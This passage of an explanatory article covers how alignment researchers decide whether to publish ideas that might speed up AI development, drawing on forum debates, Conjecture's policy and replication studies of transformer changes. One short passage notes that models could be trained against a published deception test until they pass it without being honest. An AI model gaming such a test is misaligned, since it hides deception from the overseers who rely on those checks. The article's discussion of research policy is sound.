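# Infohazard policies and private idea review among alignment researchers

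## Why alignment researchers began to vet their own ideas

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and not cause catastrophe. Researchers publish much of it openly, as preprints and on two linked internet forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where others check the work and build on it. Some researchers think open publication carries a particular danger in their field, because a result that helps people control AI may also help others build more powerful AI, or build it sooner. They call such a result a capabilities insight. Researchers who worry about capabilities insights now privately show trusted colleagues ideas they have doubts about sharing before they post them, and a few organisations have written rules on what their staff may share.

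### How safety work produces capabilities insights

Anyone who learns why a system behaves as it does also learns something about how to change it. For example, a researcher might build a tool that shows which training passages change a language model (a program that learns to predict the next word of a text) and which do not. The researcher wants the tool for safety, to trace an unwanted habit back to the text that taught it. A frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, could use the same tool to drop the passages that teach the model nothing and train an equally good model in less time.

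A real case comes close to that invented example. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a small mechanism inside transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. They worked at Anthropic, a frontier lab, and gave safety as their reason, arguing that understanding the internal structures that produce a model's outputs may help people fix today's safety problems more systematically and foresee later ones. The mechanism needs two attention heads, the components that move information between places in a text. The first head copies into each position a trace of the word just before it. The second, the induction head, uses those traces to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and makes whatever followed it then more likely now. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat".

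The team studied 34 transformers, ran more than 50,000 trials in which they disabled attention heads, and gathered evidence that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from text in its context. The evidence was strong and causal for the smallest models but only correlational for large ones.

Nine months later, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) applied the finding to engineering. The team was developing state space models, an alternative to attention. The computation these models need grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, while attention's grows with the square of the length. To find out why state space models lagged behind transformers at language, the team turned the induction-head behaviour into a test and added a related one, associative recall, in which a model must return the value paired with a given key. Small transformers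 scored 100 per cent on both. Two existing state space designs scored 35.6 and 6.8 per cent on the first test, where guessing scores 5, and 86 and 78 per cent on the second, where guessing scores 25.

Fu and colleagues inferred from these failures that the designs could not remember what came after a particular event or compare words across a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to do both. H3 scored 100 and 99.8 per cent. On ordinary web text, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was within 0.4 points of that of a transformer of the same size, whereas the best earlier state space design had trailed by 3.4. A hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer by one point.

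The case supports the modest claim that interpretability research, the effort to work out what goes on inside a network, gave Fu and colleagues a small test that pointed to what their design could not do. They credit other work for associative recall. They also report training four to eight times faster than attention on long texts, but that speed came from FlashConv, a separate algorithm for running the calculations efficiently on graphics chips, not from induction heads. They did not need the underlying theory to be certain. Olsson and colleagues had offered it as a hypothesis with preliminary evidence, which was enough to guide the engineering.

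In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) called this side effect a capabilities externality. It occurs when a researcher raises a model's score on a safety measure by making the model more capable in general, rather than by improving that measure alone. Their main example is training a model on human preferences. Users prefer smarter models, so a model that learns to please them at summarising, answering questions and writing code also becomes more capable in general. Work on truthfulness has the same problem, since being truthful partly means being accurate, and accuracy is a capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika held that greater capability has mixed effects on safety, and that safety researchers should therefore show an improvement beyond what general progress would have brought anyway.

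### The argument for withholding

An accidental gift to AI developers matters only if timing matters. The argument for holding some results back runs as follows.

1. People will at some point build AI systems that could cause a catastrophe unless their builders know how to make them safe.
2. Nobody knows this yet, and finding out takes years of research.
3. The safety work must therefore be complete before such systems exist, because afterwards it may come too late.
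4. Some results from safety research bring dangerous systems closer by more than they bring the completed safety work closer.
5. Publishing such a result leaves less time for safety and so does net harm, however true, useful and well meant the result may be.

The "more" in the fourth premise is measured in months. Publishing a paper does harm when it brings dangerous systems forward by more months than it brings safety work forward. Suppose dangerous systems are due in 120 months and adequate safety methods in 126. A paper that saves developers three months and safety researchers one moves those dates to 117 and 125, so the shortfall grows from six months to eight. A paper that speeds up developers a little and safety researchers a lot is still worth publishing, so the argument does not apply to every paper that advances capabilities.

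Critics can attack the argument in several places. Some deny that safety work can run ahead of capabilities, because they think the problems worth studying appear only in more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that many neglected safety problems can already be studied, and that safety researchers can let the rest of the field advance capabilities and then use what it builds. Others accept the premises but doubt that the fourth often applies. If developers would have found the same idea next month, publication saves them a month at most. Withholding a result also keeps it from some of the people who could use it for safety, and that loss counts against secrecy. Some researchers still lean towards caution because they can publish a withheld result later but cannot recall a published one.

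### Infohazard and exfohazard

Alignment researchers call such results "infohazards", short for "information hazards", a term they borrowed from philosophy. In *Information Hazards* (2011), Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread or potential spread of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". He meant the definition to be broad, and his examples range from the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen to a job applicant losing out to a rival who knows more.

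Two of Bostrom's categories of information hazard fit AI research closely. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk even without details. For example, a well-prepared developer may need only the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea that is already public, which greatly helps an adversary who has countless options to choose from. Bostrom also warned that clumsy suppression tends to backfire because people who notice it infer that the secret is valuable. He catalogued these harms without estimating how often they outweigh the benefits of open knowledge.

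In July 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, objected to how his colleagues were using the word "infohazard". *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info* (Yudkowsky, 2022) asks readers to imagine a cheap way of making nuclear weapons from household materials. Knowing the method would not hurt the average person, who might even profit by selling it, but society would rather nobody knew it than everybody. Yudkowsky wanted to keep "infohazard" for information that people would not want to be told, such as the ending of a novel. The word had picked up "strange and mystical connotations" from that sense, and he worried about attaching them to the much more mundane danger of information like the weapons method. He settled on "exfohazard" for information that is harmless to the person who knows it but dangerous if widely known. A recipe for faster AI training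 is an example, since reading it does not harm the reader and may well help their career.

Several readers objected that Bostrom's paper had already defined "infohazard", that people mostly used it in the collective sense, and that the rarer, personal sense should get the new word. Another reader thought the established definition was already too broad because it covers anything that somebody would like to suppress. A leader hiding misconduct could call the facts an infohazard and sound public-spirited, so this reader thought anyone who uses the word should give reasons.

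Usage is still mixed. Two weeks after Yudkowsky's post, Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* acknowledged both meanings but kept "infohazard" for information that would speed up the building of powerful AI, its usual sense in discussions of publication policy. "Exfohazard" is also still in use. *Can knowledge hurt you?*, an explainer from February 2025, describes it as Yudkowsky's term for a wide category that includes classified military plans and trade secrets.

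### From a call for rules to a dispute about publishing

At first each organisation settled the matter for itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, decided in 2018 to share less of its work by default, as it explained in *2018 update our new research directions*. On 21 September 2020 Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, asked for something common to the whole field in a forum post with the title "Needed: AI infohazard policy". She thought it unreasonable to expect every researcher to solve the problem alone, since the decision takes knowledge of how scientific progress behaves as well as knowledge of AI. Organisations might have internal rules, but as far as she knew they did not discuss them with one another, and policies that look sensible one by one can add up to a bad result. She listed the questions that a shared policy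 should answer:

- What criteria determine whether a researcher should publish a result?
- What are good channels for asking advice on that decision?
- What should a researcher do with a potentially dangerous result: circulate it in a narrow circle, and if so which one, or run experiments in secret, and of what kind?

She also asked what precautions are reasonable when testing new AI algorithms, such as limiting computing power or requiring researchers to consult someone first. The sections on estimating an idea's usefulness to a frontier lab and on weighing its benefits cover the criteria. The section on asking trusted people covers the channels, and those on software flaws and on Conjecture's document cover how to handle dangerous results. Precautions for testing are a separate subject.

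Kosoy offered considerations about what to publish, but no answers. She thought some results might be good to publish even if they shortened the time to powerful AI. She also thought researchers should usually not start work that they could never publish, although the implications sometimes become clear only later. In her view, most results should be public while no single group could reach safe and highly capable AI alone, but the case for secrecy would grow once one group might be able to.

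The replies started arguments that continued for years. One commenter doubted that anyone could write a policy in advance, because new insights are almost by definition unforeseen, but strongly favoured talking to a few senior people before publishing. A second proposed grading each result on how practical and surprising it is and how much progress it makes towards some missing ingredient of powerful AI, but conceded that the list of missing ingredients might itself be an infohazard. A third thought it unwise for alignment researchers to settle such rules without the wider machine-learning community. Kosoy answered that she wanted guidelines for her own research and for others who shared her assumptions. She said the wider AI community did not share them and was the group she wanted to withhold things from.

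Nearly two years passed before an organisation published detailed rules. Conjecture, an AI safety company, posted its policy on 29 July 2022, which labels each project secret, private or public. The company wrote that alignment research can produce insights into making AI more capable, and that some of its employees were certain to come across them. Kosoy's first question remained unsettled in the field. Roman Leventov was still asking what the best current policy for safety research was in a November 2022 post listed on LessWrong's *Information Hazards* index page.

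In 2023 the argument turned to interpretability, the branch of alignment research that had produced the induction-heads finding. "If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous", written by a supporter of such research, held that there are reasons to keep even this work private, though they might be outweighed. A post of 21 April asked whether researchers should publish interpretability work. By October a post titled "I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines" had made the opposite complaint. In December Thane Ruthenis urged researchers not to spread information that would be exfohazardous on somebody else's view of AI risk, even if they found that view implausible. Three days later another member linked to an essay on the problems with the forum's concept of an infohazard. In 2024 Tamsin Leake went furthest, asking people to stop publishing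 ideas about AI altogether.

By December 2026, AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, wrote most of the code at the leading labs, and did a growing share of their research. The posts of 2020 to 2024 were written when people still did most of that work, and when one researcher would have a capabilities insight and another might read it.

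## Estimating whether an idea is new or useful to a frontier lab

To weigh the harm of posting an idea against its benefit, researchers have to estimate how likely the post is to help a frontier lab. For it to help, the lab must not already have the idea, and the idea must work, including in training runs far larger than the researcher could afford. Someone with a say over the lab's experiments must also notice the idea, believe it and spend computing power on it. If any of these conditions fails, the lab gains nothing, so the chance that the post helps is the product of the separate chances and is smaller than any one of them.

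### The case for low odds

In May 2024 two alignment researchers, Leo Gao and Lawrence Chan, argued in reply to Tamsin Leake's post that these chances are usually small. Gao sympathised with caution but thought Leake had badly underestimated how hard it is to advance capabilities much, since most papers in the field make no progress at all. He also doubted that researchers at the labs would listen to a good idea from an unknown person. They are busy persuading colleagues of their own theories of how to reach powerful AI, he argued, and have learned to ignore proposals that lack strong experimental evidence or the backing of someone with a record of being right. Gao thought that ideas are plentiful and that knowing which ones are correct is what is valuable.

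Chan agreed and explained why researchers overrate their own ideas. The frontier is far ahead of most people, and much of it is secret, so people who neither work at a leading lab nor keep up with the newest papers tend to think their insights are more novel than they are. Newcomers also seldom learn how many clever ideas failed. Much of the elegant work on Bayesian neural networks turned out to be useless. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, and Adam, a rule for adjusting a network's weights, became standard, but arguably not for the reasons their inventors gave. Chan thought that alignment work had produced very few capabilities insights, if any. The induction-heads finding that Fu and colleagues used is a partial counterexample.

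The secrecy Chan described has, if anything, deepened. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually close access to Anthropic when it prepared its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The redactions leave outsiders with much less evidence about whether Anthropic already uses a particular training method. An outsider's idea for such a method is less likely to be new than it looks, and the outsider has no way to confirm that.

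### Newcomers' ideas and neglected ideas

Other forum members thought this reasoning excused newcomers too easily. A self-described hobbyist had an idea for connecting a language model to conventional software, but doubted that a complete amateur could contribute much to capabilities. A more experienced member replied that the hobbyist might be too modest. A first-year student with a theory that would overturn the field is probably wrong, but one who combines two narrow techniques from different areas may have found something new, especially in a field as young as AI.

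Another member agreed that the labs had probably already had the idea, but denied that this made it safe to discuss. This member supposed that for almost any idea an alignment researcher has, somebody at each lab has had an equivalent one. That person may not decide what the lab works on, or may not believe in the idea enough to spend a limited research budget on it. The member's example was o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering and released in 2024. By this account, its core ideas were circulating in 2022, and OpenAI took about a year to build a prototype and about another year to finish the product.

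If that is right, public discussion can help a lab without telling it anything new. It may remind a senior researcher of an old idea, or make the idea respectable enough that a failed attempt would hurt its backers less. Bostrom's attention hazard covers this kind of harm. The same argument makes most posts less likely to influence a lab, because a lab that tries few of its own ideas will try few of anyone else's. In practice, the argument matters for ideas that are already public. A researcher considering one of those should ask whether wider discussion would move it up a lab's list of things to try.

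### How often published ideas survive a second test

There is some evidence on how often an improvement works outside the setting where its inventors tried it. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Fedus, Narang and colleagues investigated why the field had adopted so few of the many proposed changes to the transformer. They rebuilt more than 40 of them in a single codebase, as variants of one model with 223 million parameters, and trained every variant on the same web text with the same settings. They then fine-tuned each variant on language understanding, summarising and question answering, and separately trained each from scratch to translate English into German.

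Most of the changes made no meaningful improvement. Most of those that helped either were minor, such as a different activation function (the simple non-linear step inside each layer), or made the model larger or slower. The developers of several other helpful changes had built them in the same code the team was using.

The team checked its own work for mistakes by writing to the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the new versions were correct. It also checked whether using fixed settings had put the less successful techniques at a disadvantage, by trying 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly. Only two beat the design's starting result. The best reached a loss, a measure of prediction error, of 2.265, which was worse than the plain transformer's 2.182 after the same amount of training. Fedus and colleagues thought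 the most likely explanation was that improvements often fail to carry over from one implementation or task to another.

Five years later, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer proposals and a larger model in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026). They compared 19 modifications with a standard model of 1.2 billion parameters, scoring each on the average of 12 benchmarks. They trained the standard model three times from different random starts to measure how much its score varied by chance. Six modifications beat it by more than twice that variation, six trailed it by more than twice that variation, and seven fell in between. With 19 comparisons, some will look good by luck, and only two gains survived a statistical correction for this. One of the two, HybridNorm, failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters.

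Zhao and colleagues estimate that about five of the 40 or more ideas tested in the 2021 exercise were meaningful improvements, roughly one in eight. The strictest count from their own tests is one in 19. Both teams tested ideas that researchers had already built and published, nearly always with a claimed gain, and neither set was a random sample. An untested idea from someone new to the field seems unlikely to do better, so these rates are a reasonable rough ceiling for such ideas.

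The 2026 results are somewhat more favorable to new ideas than the title suggests. Seven modifications that had looked at least slightly helpful at 1.2 billion parameters completed training at 3 billion, and all seven beat the standard model, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. Six of them had not survived the statistical correction at the smaller size. The standard model was trained only once at 3 billion, so the size of these gains is uncertain, but small improvements may be more common than the corrected count implies. HyperConnections was one of the failures, but its inventors report a benefit in a model with 671 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues tested a simplified version at a small fraction of that size.

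Small experiments can make an idea look better or worse than it is at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes improvements that help little or even do harm in small training runs but pay off more as the runs grow. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a design is 1.1 times as efficient as the usual one in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A researcher with a few graphics chips might dismiss such a design as worthless but would have seen HybridNorm as a success.

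Successful ideas tend to spread. Two changes that helped in 2021, an activation function called SwiGLU and a simpler way of normalising signals, are part of the standard model that Zhao and colleagues started from. The Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral model families share that design. So an idea that passes a fair test is much more likely to reach the labs than the success rate for all ideas suggests.

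Models improve through better training data as well as changes to the transformer. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, 10¹⁹ operations, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better recipes. They studied only pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, and at a scale far below a lab's. If the labs' experience is similar, a method for choosing training text, such as the imagined tool that traces a model's habits back to particular passages, deserves more caution than another variation on the transformer.

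### Two outsiders' ideas that spread

In June 2023 a hobbyist known online as kaiokendev found a way to make LLaMA, Meta's openly available model, process longer texts. Meta had trained LLaMA on passages of up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model keeps track of word order by rotating its internal representation of each token through an angle that grows with the token's position, so positions beyond 2,048 produced angles that had not occurred in training. Kaiokendev compressed the positions so that token 8,000 got the angle that token 2,000 had before. With that change and some further training, the model could process about 8,000 tokens.

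Within days, researchers at Meta published the same method under the name position interpolation, extending the limit to about 32,000 tokens and acknowledging Kaiokendev's post as concurrent work. Other enthusiasts soon refined the method in public, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, later used one of the refinements, YaRN, in its models. Kaiokendev's idea was correct and useful, and people noticed it at once, but the post gave Meta almost nothing because Meta already had the idea. If the post saved anyone time, it was developers with fewer researchers.

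The optimiser Muon is a stronger case for caution. An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights, and for years almost everyone used Adam or its close relative AdamW. In late 2024 Keller Jordan, then working outside the frontier labs, devised Muon with several collaborators during a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. An optimiser's changes to a layer tend to be concentrated in a few directions, and Muon evens them out so that the layer also learns along the others. Muon improved the contest's speed record by a factor of 1.35.

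In February 2025 Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, reported that with some adjustments Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW. That July it released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model trained with a version of Muon. The idea had gone from a hobby-sized contest to one of the largest open models in about nine months. Anyone could run the code and time it, so the idea came with the evidence that Gao thought most proposals lacked.

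These two successes don't show how often newcomers' ideas work, because there is no similar record of the outsiders' ideas that failed. It is also not publicly known whether any closed lab already had something like Muon in 2024. If one did, publishing Muon helped that lab's rivals more than the lab itself. Estimating newcomers' success rate would require a set of their ideas collected before anyone knew which ones worked, and neither these cases nor the transformer re-tests provide one.

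### What 2026 changes

Good ideas about training have become more valuable to the labs. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities, although he still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

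Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, from Kaplan's figures, that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same prediction error after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. A researcher who judged ideas only by their effect on prediction error could therefore miss an important insight about reinforcement learning.

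AI systems have also become good at trying out ideas. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how efficiently a human or AI researcher picks experiments. It has eight open-ended tasks of the kind that labs work on, such as selecting pretraining text, and allows 40 hours on one GPU per attempt. The participant chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the AI systems with the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 human experts.

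Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, doubled only every 14.6 months.

This weakens one of Gao's reasons for low odds. A busy researcher has to choose which suggestions to take seriously, but a lab that can have an AI system try a suggestion for a few hundred dollars can be less choosy. Models are also getting better at predicting an experiment's result before anyone runs it. On 1,173 past experiments, the newest had closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best achievable prediction. But a lab with such systems will probably reach the same idea on its own sooner,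 so publication saves it less time.

How far models can replace an outsider depends on the type of idea. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label 540 of the AI submissions by originality, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. Most of the efficient attempts combined published components. The experts invented no new components either. Of their submissions, 72 per cent combined known parts, 20 per cent followed a known recipe, and 8 per cent altered a component. Forty hours on one chip may leave little room for invention. But models are now good at combining two known techniques, which is what the hobbyist's defender thought a newcomer could do.

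The benchmark is limited to tasks with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by about half, though four tasks were too few for the drop to be statistically significant. They also supplied the problems, so an outsider who points out a problem worth solving that the labs have overlooked may still give them something their own systems would not.

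### Multiplying the chances

The table gives a rough calculation for one lab and two ideas, to show how much each part of the estimate matters. One idea is untested, and the other has already made training faster in experiments. All the inputs are assumed, and each probability applies only if the conditions above it hold.

| Input (all assumed) | Untested idea | Tested training speed-up |
|---|---|---|
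| Chance that the idea is new to the lab | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Chance that it works at the lab's scale | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the lab notices and adopts it | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Days by which it then speeds up the lab | 10 | 10 |
| Expected acceleration | 0.001 day | 0.75 day |

For the untested idea, the product is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 10 days = 0.001 day, or about a minute and a half. For the tested speed-up, it is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 days = 0.75 day, or 18 hours, which is 750 times as much. The 0.05 is close to the one in 19 that passed both of Zhao and colleagues' hurdles. The corresponding 0.5 for the tested speed-up has weaker support because it is based on only their two corrected winners, one of which failed at the larger size. No source supports the other figures. The table gives a tested idea a higher chance of being new because a gain over an up-to-date model at least rules out that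 the idea is already part of the standard public design.

The small estimate for the untested idea is sensitive to its inputs. If all three chances are really ten times higher, the estimate rises to a full day. The assumption of ten days matters as much, because a few insights may be worth far more than the rest. If success would bring the lab forward by a year, the original chances give 0.0365 day, or about 53 minutes. Chan anticipated the argument that rare, very valuable insights account for most of the total harm, and thought that anyone who made it still needed to explain plausibly how alignment work would produce such an insight.

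The same calculation can include the changes of 2026. Suppose automated experiments raise the chance that the lab adopts the tested speed-up from 0.5 to 0.8, but the lab would soon have found it anyway, so publication saves two days instead of ten. The result falls from 0.75 days to 0.24. If publication still saved ten days, the result would rise to 1.2 days.

### Signs that an idea deserves caution

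The strongest sign is that somebody has tested the idea and the gain held up. Chan, despite his doubts, told researchers to reconsider publishing if they had found a better way to initialise a network, a way to use GPUs more efficiently, or some other easy change that improves training, and had confirmed it in small or medium-sized experiments. He added that anyone who goes out of their way to run such a test should notice that they are doing capabilities research. But he also warned that people who are too afraid to investigate an idea keep overestimating it.

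A researcher can escape part of this bind. Searching for earlier work often deflates an idea and gives the labs nothing. Evidence may also turn up without a special test, as when a change that a safety team made for its own convenience halves the time its experiments take. In that case the researcher already holds what a lab would want, and should look at how solid the gain is:

- **Chance.** Zhao and colleagues found that the standard model's average score varied by about 0.2 of a percentage point between random starts, and they treat a claimed gain below about half a point as noise. A gain that reappears over several starts is more worrying than one good run.
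- **Performance on tasks.** Prediction error alone can mislead. One modification, sigmoid attention, came within 2.4 per cent of the standard model's error and still scored 16 percentage points lower on the benchmarks.
- **Size.** A gain that persists when the model becomes several times larger has passed the test that HybridNorm failed.
- **Other people's code.** Fedus and colleagues recommended trying a modification in several unrelated codebases with the settings held fixed. A method that works there without fresh tuning will probably work in a lab's code too.

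Researchers can check for some signs of an idea's usefulness without running an experiment. An idea deserves more thought if it concerns the choice of training data, or if lab researchers are already debating the subject and a good argument might settle what they try next. Ease of use also matters. Softpick, the one modification that passed both of Zhao and colleagues' hurdles, changes a single line of a transformer's code, so a lab that read about it could begin testing it the same day.

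## Weighing the help to alignment against the help to AI developers

An idea that deserves caution may still be worth publishing. The case for withholding it depends on whether publication would bring dangerous systems forward by more months than it would bring safety methods forward. Nobody can measure either number in advance, so researchers have argued about what to count on each side and what to do when the answer is unclear.

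### What counts, and who should see it

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, made this comparison for research that tries to explain, part by part, how a neural network computes its outputs. They thought publication was clearly good unless it advanced capabilities more than alignment. Alignment is probably hard enough to need many people who can build on one another's work. Open publication lets newcomers and poorly connected researchers join in and earns researchers the citations that academic careers depend on. It also improves the work, because people explain and check their findings more carefully when they expect readers.

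An interpretability finding can help AI developers directly if it includes a way to improve the network. It can also give someone else the idea for an improvement, as the induction-heads finding did for two capabilities papers whose authors confirmed the connection. A good interpretability tool could also shorten each round of experiments, for example by showing whether fine-tuning has taught a model a particular concept.

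Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make networks easier to interpret that had also made them more capable, but they did not find this very reassuring. They thought a finding probably helps developers roughly in proportion to how much it helps alignment, so interpretability may have done little harm only because it was still too weak to have much effect of any kind. They also expected a few findings to have most of the effect, so someone who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one.

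They gave less weight to some other harms. Developers might train models against a published test for deception until the models pass it without being honest, so the field should keep some tests in reserve. Future AI systems might also read the research.

Hobbhahn and Chan raised the point, in favour of publishing, that developers will improve their models anyway, and that a model improved through understanding may be safer than one improved by scale and trial and error. But they expected other people to quickly modify such a model in ways that made it harder to interpret. James Payor, commenting on their post, worried more broadly that each time researchers understand networks a little better, somebody uses that understanding to build a more complicated network that nobody understands.

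Their recommendation was to choose an audience for each piece of work. They listed four, from smallest to largest:

1. a private document for a few people whom the researcher trusts to keep it confidential
2. a post on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, where an unusually large share of readers care about alignment
3. a public preprint, the least that academics will count as research
4. a paper at a major conference

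Most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a small community working on similar problems, so sharing work with a small audience keeps much of that benefit. Work with high potential to advance AI capabilities should therefore go first to a few trusted people, and work with low potential should be shared widely. Ranking venues by audience size is only approximate, because a forum post that spreads on social media can reach more people than a conference paper.

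Hobbhahn and Chan considered general insights into how networks work the riskiest, since these can change how developers design or train models. They saw less risk in methods for detecting something inside a network, and very little in one more example of a known type of mechanism. They advised researchers who are unsure to ask somebody more senior, but thought people doing a first project without a mentor need not worry much, because such a project is very unlikely to do serious harm.

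If help to developers rises in proportion to help to alignment, this sorting rule sends the most valuable work to the fewest people. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher whose opinion the post included, expected the two to rise together. He thought alignment would require understanding a language model well enough to write one as good as GPT-2, a 2019 model, by hand, and that such understanding could lead to massive capability gains. A commenter on the post made a comparison to quantum mechanics, which has no separate branches for bombs and reactors, and doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights would favour alignment.

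Others thought researchers could still tell some cases apart. Stephen Casper pointed out that many techniques make a network easier to interpret but reduce its performance, which gives developers little reason to adopt them and researchers an extra reason to publish. Neel Nanda suggested asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. He thought tracking less direct effects was too hard and would paralyse people. He also thought the choice of project mattered more than whether to publish, since research that would do harm if published was probably not worth doing.

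### Relying on nobody paying attention

In 2022 the alignment theorist John Wentworth set out principles of privacy for researchers like himself. He started from the premise that nobody cares about a researcher's ideas. The typical paper gets almost no citations, and most people who cite a paper have not read it. Turning a theoretical idea into something useful takes months of work and often further insights, and most ideas never get that far. Practitioners therefore ignore ideas until they see a striking demonstration or recognise a famous name.

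Wentworth concluded that most theorists could write freely as long as they published no such demonstrations, had little reputation outside alignment, and were not working on anything that would directly and immediately advance capabilities by a lot. These conditions still matter after publication, because a researcher who becomes famous will draw readers to their old posts. He would not publish a result with an immediate use, and might tell nobody about it, because even with only a handful of readers, one may build the demonstration. He reserved precautions against spies for the rare result that would give a very large gain with little further work, and only if a spy agency was likely to be watching.

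He expected most secrecy to be temporary, lasting until a small test showed whether the idea mattered. If several people have the same idea, the least cautious of them decides whether it gets out. But Wentworth thought an idea that many people have would not stay secret for long anyway.

One commenter replied that Wentworth was worrying about the wrong readers, because most practitioners may follow fashion but a few pioneers look where others do not. The commenter compared this to engineers competing to build the fastest train while one person tries to build the first rocket. Only the rocket builder would be searching for an obscure paper on heat-resistant tiles. Wentworth largely agreed. There was so little technical work on abstraction, his own subject, that anyone looking for it could well find his, and a pioneer could recognise useful theory without a demonstration.

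Another commenter objected to this defence, saying that work nobody reads cannot help alignment either, and that an obscure field will not attract the talent it needs. Wentworth answered that people who think hard about alignment end up asking the questions his work addresses, while people who simply push towards powerful AI are much less likely to. If so, obscure work would mostly reach the right readers. This argument is reasonable for ordinary practitioners, but the pioneers also know what to look for.

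Ideas are also neglected partly because readers have limited time. One person pointed out in a reply that an AI system trained on a researcher's posts can process all of them, but thought this was mostly good because it would make AI systems better at alignment research. Now that a lab can have an AI system test a suggestion for a few hundred dollars, obscurity probably protects an idea less than it did in 2022.

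### Leake's case for publishing almost nothing

Gao and Chan's argument that outsiders' ideas rarely help a lab was a reply to a May 2024 post by Tamsin Leake, which left much less room for judgement. Leake described alignment as a race that alignment researchers need to finish first, however long they take. Far more people work on capabilities, and they have more money. A slightly wrong alignment method can still produce a dangerous system. Leake also suspected that alignment researchers reason better on average and so need other people's ideas less. Leake therefore concluded that publishing almost any idea about AI helps developers more than alignment, and that such ideas should be shared only privately among trusted alignment researchers. The main exception, given in a later comment, was research on what goals an AI should have and related theory.

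Leake argued that a small effect does not make it acceptable to publish a post that slightly favours developers. The chance of catastrophe depends on many small effects, so on this view each person should ask only whether theirs raises or lowers it. But the direction is hardest to judge when the effect is small. If a researcher's guess could be off by a week either way, an estimate that a post helps developers by one extra hour is almost no evidence of its true direction.

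Several readers also thought zero tolerance would rule out nearly everything. One asked whether it covered AI that generates music, which raises demand for the chips all developers use, or models of primate vision, and whether Turing and Babbage should have kept quiet. Another pointed out that even Leake's exception for studying agency fails the test, because that work must help capabilities a little. In the comments, Leake agreed that people should do whatever has the best expected result, but said many people were overrating the benefits of publishing. That claim is much easier to defend than the original advice to post nothing.

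**Public ideas can still do harm.** Leake argued that attention to a public idea is a matter of degree, so people should avoid drawing even slightly more attention to one that is already widely known. The earlier account of o1 supports this for techniques that a lab knows but has not pursued, and Conjecture adopted a related rule against showing interest in known techniques. Wentworth had earlier disagreed, arguing that it is usually fine to repeat an idea that has been public for some time without spreading, because its failure to spread shows that it is not very catchy. He made an exception for people with a large following.

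Leake's premise has a large downside when people apply it to ordinary knowledge. One critic had written posts about the basics of deep learning and thought that readers who understood the technology would make better decisions about it. A supporter of Leake replied that these posts did more harm than good and that their author should discuss such things only in private messages. But developers already know the basics, so the posts must do very little harm, and many of the people who would lose these explanations are trying to understand the risk.

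Leake conceded that alignment work would be harder without open discussion but thought it could succeed. Leake thought alignment needs more work that must be done in sequence, so extra time would help more than extra participants. Leake admitted that no system for sharing ideas privately existed, and advised people to keep their ideas to themselves or, if that was too difficult, to stop thinking about AI.

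Chan answered that alignment needs outside criticism more than capabilities research does. A developer can change a model and see whether its prediction error falls, but a researcher with a theory of how models might deceive people often has no benchmark that would expose a mistake, and depends on colleagues to find it. Another reader noted that delay helps only if people do something useful with it, and expected far less to happen if everyone worried about catastrophe stopped publishing. The critic who wrote about deep learning said that a civilisation's best people "can't do their best thinking under the conditions of paranoid secrecy".

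Chan also objected that Leake's reasoning seemed to imply that current alignment research does almost nothing for alignment. If that were true, he argued, people should stop doing the research, and doing it privately would not solve the problem.

### Soares's closed network

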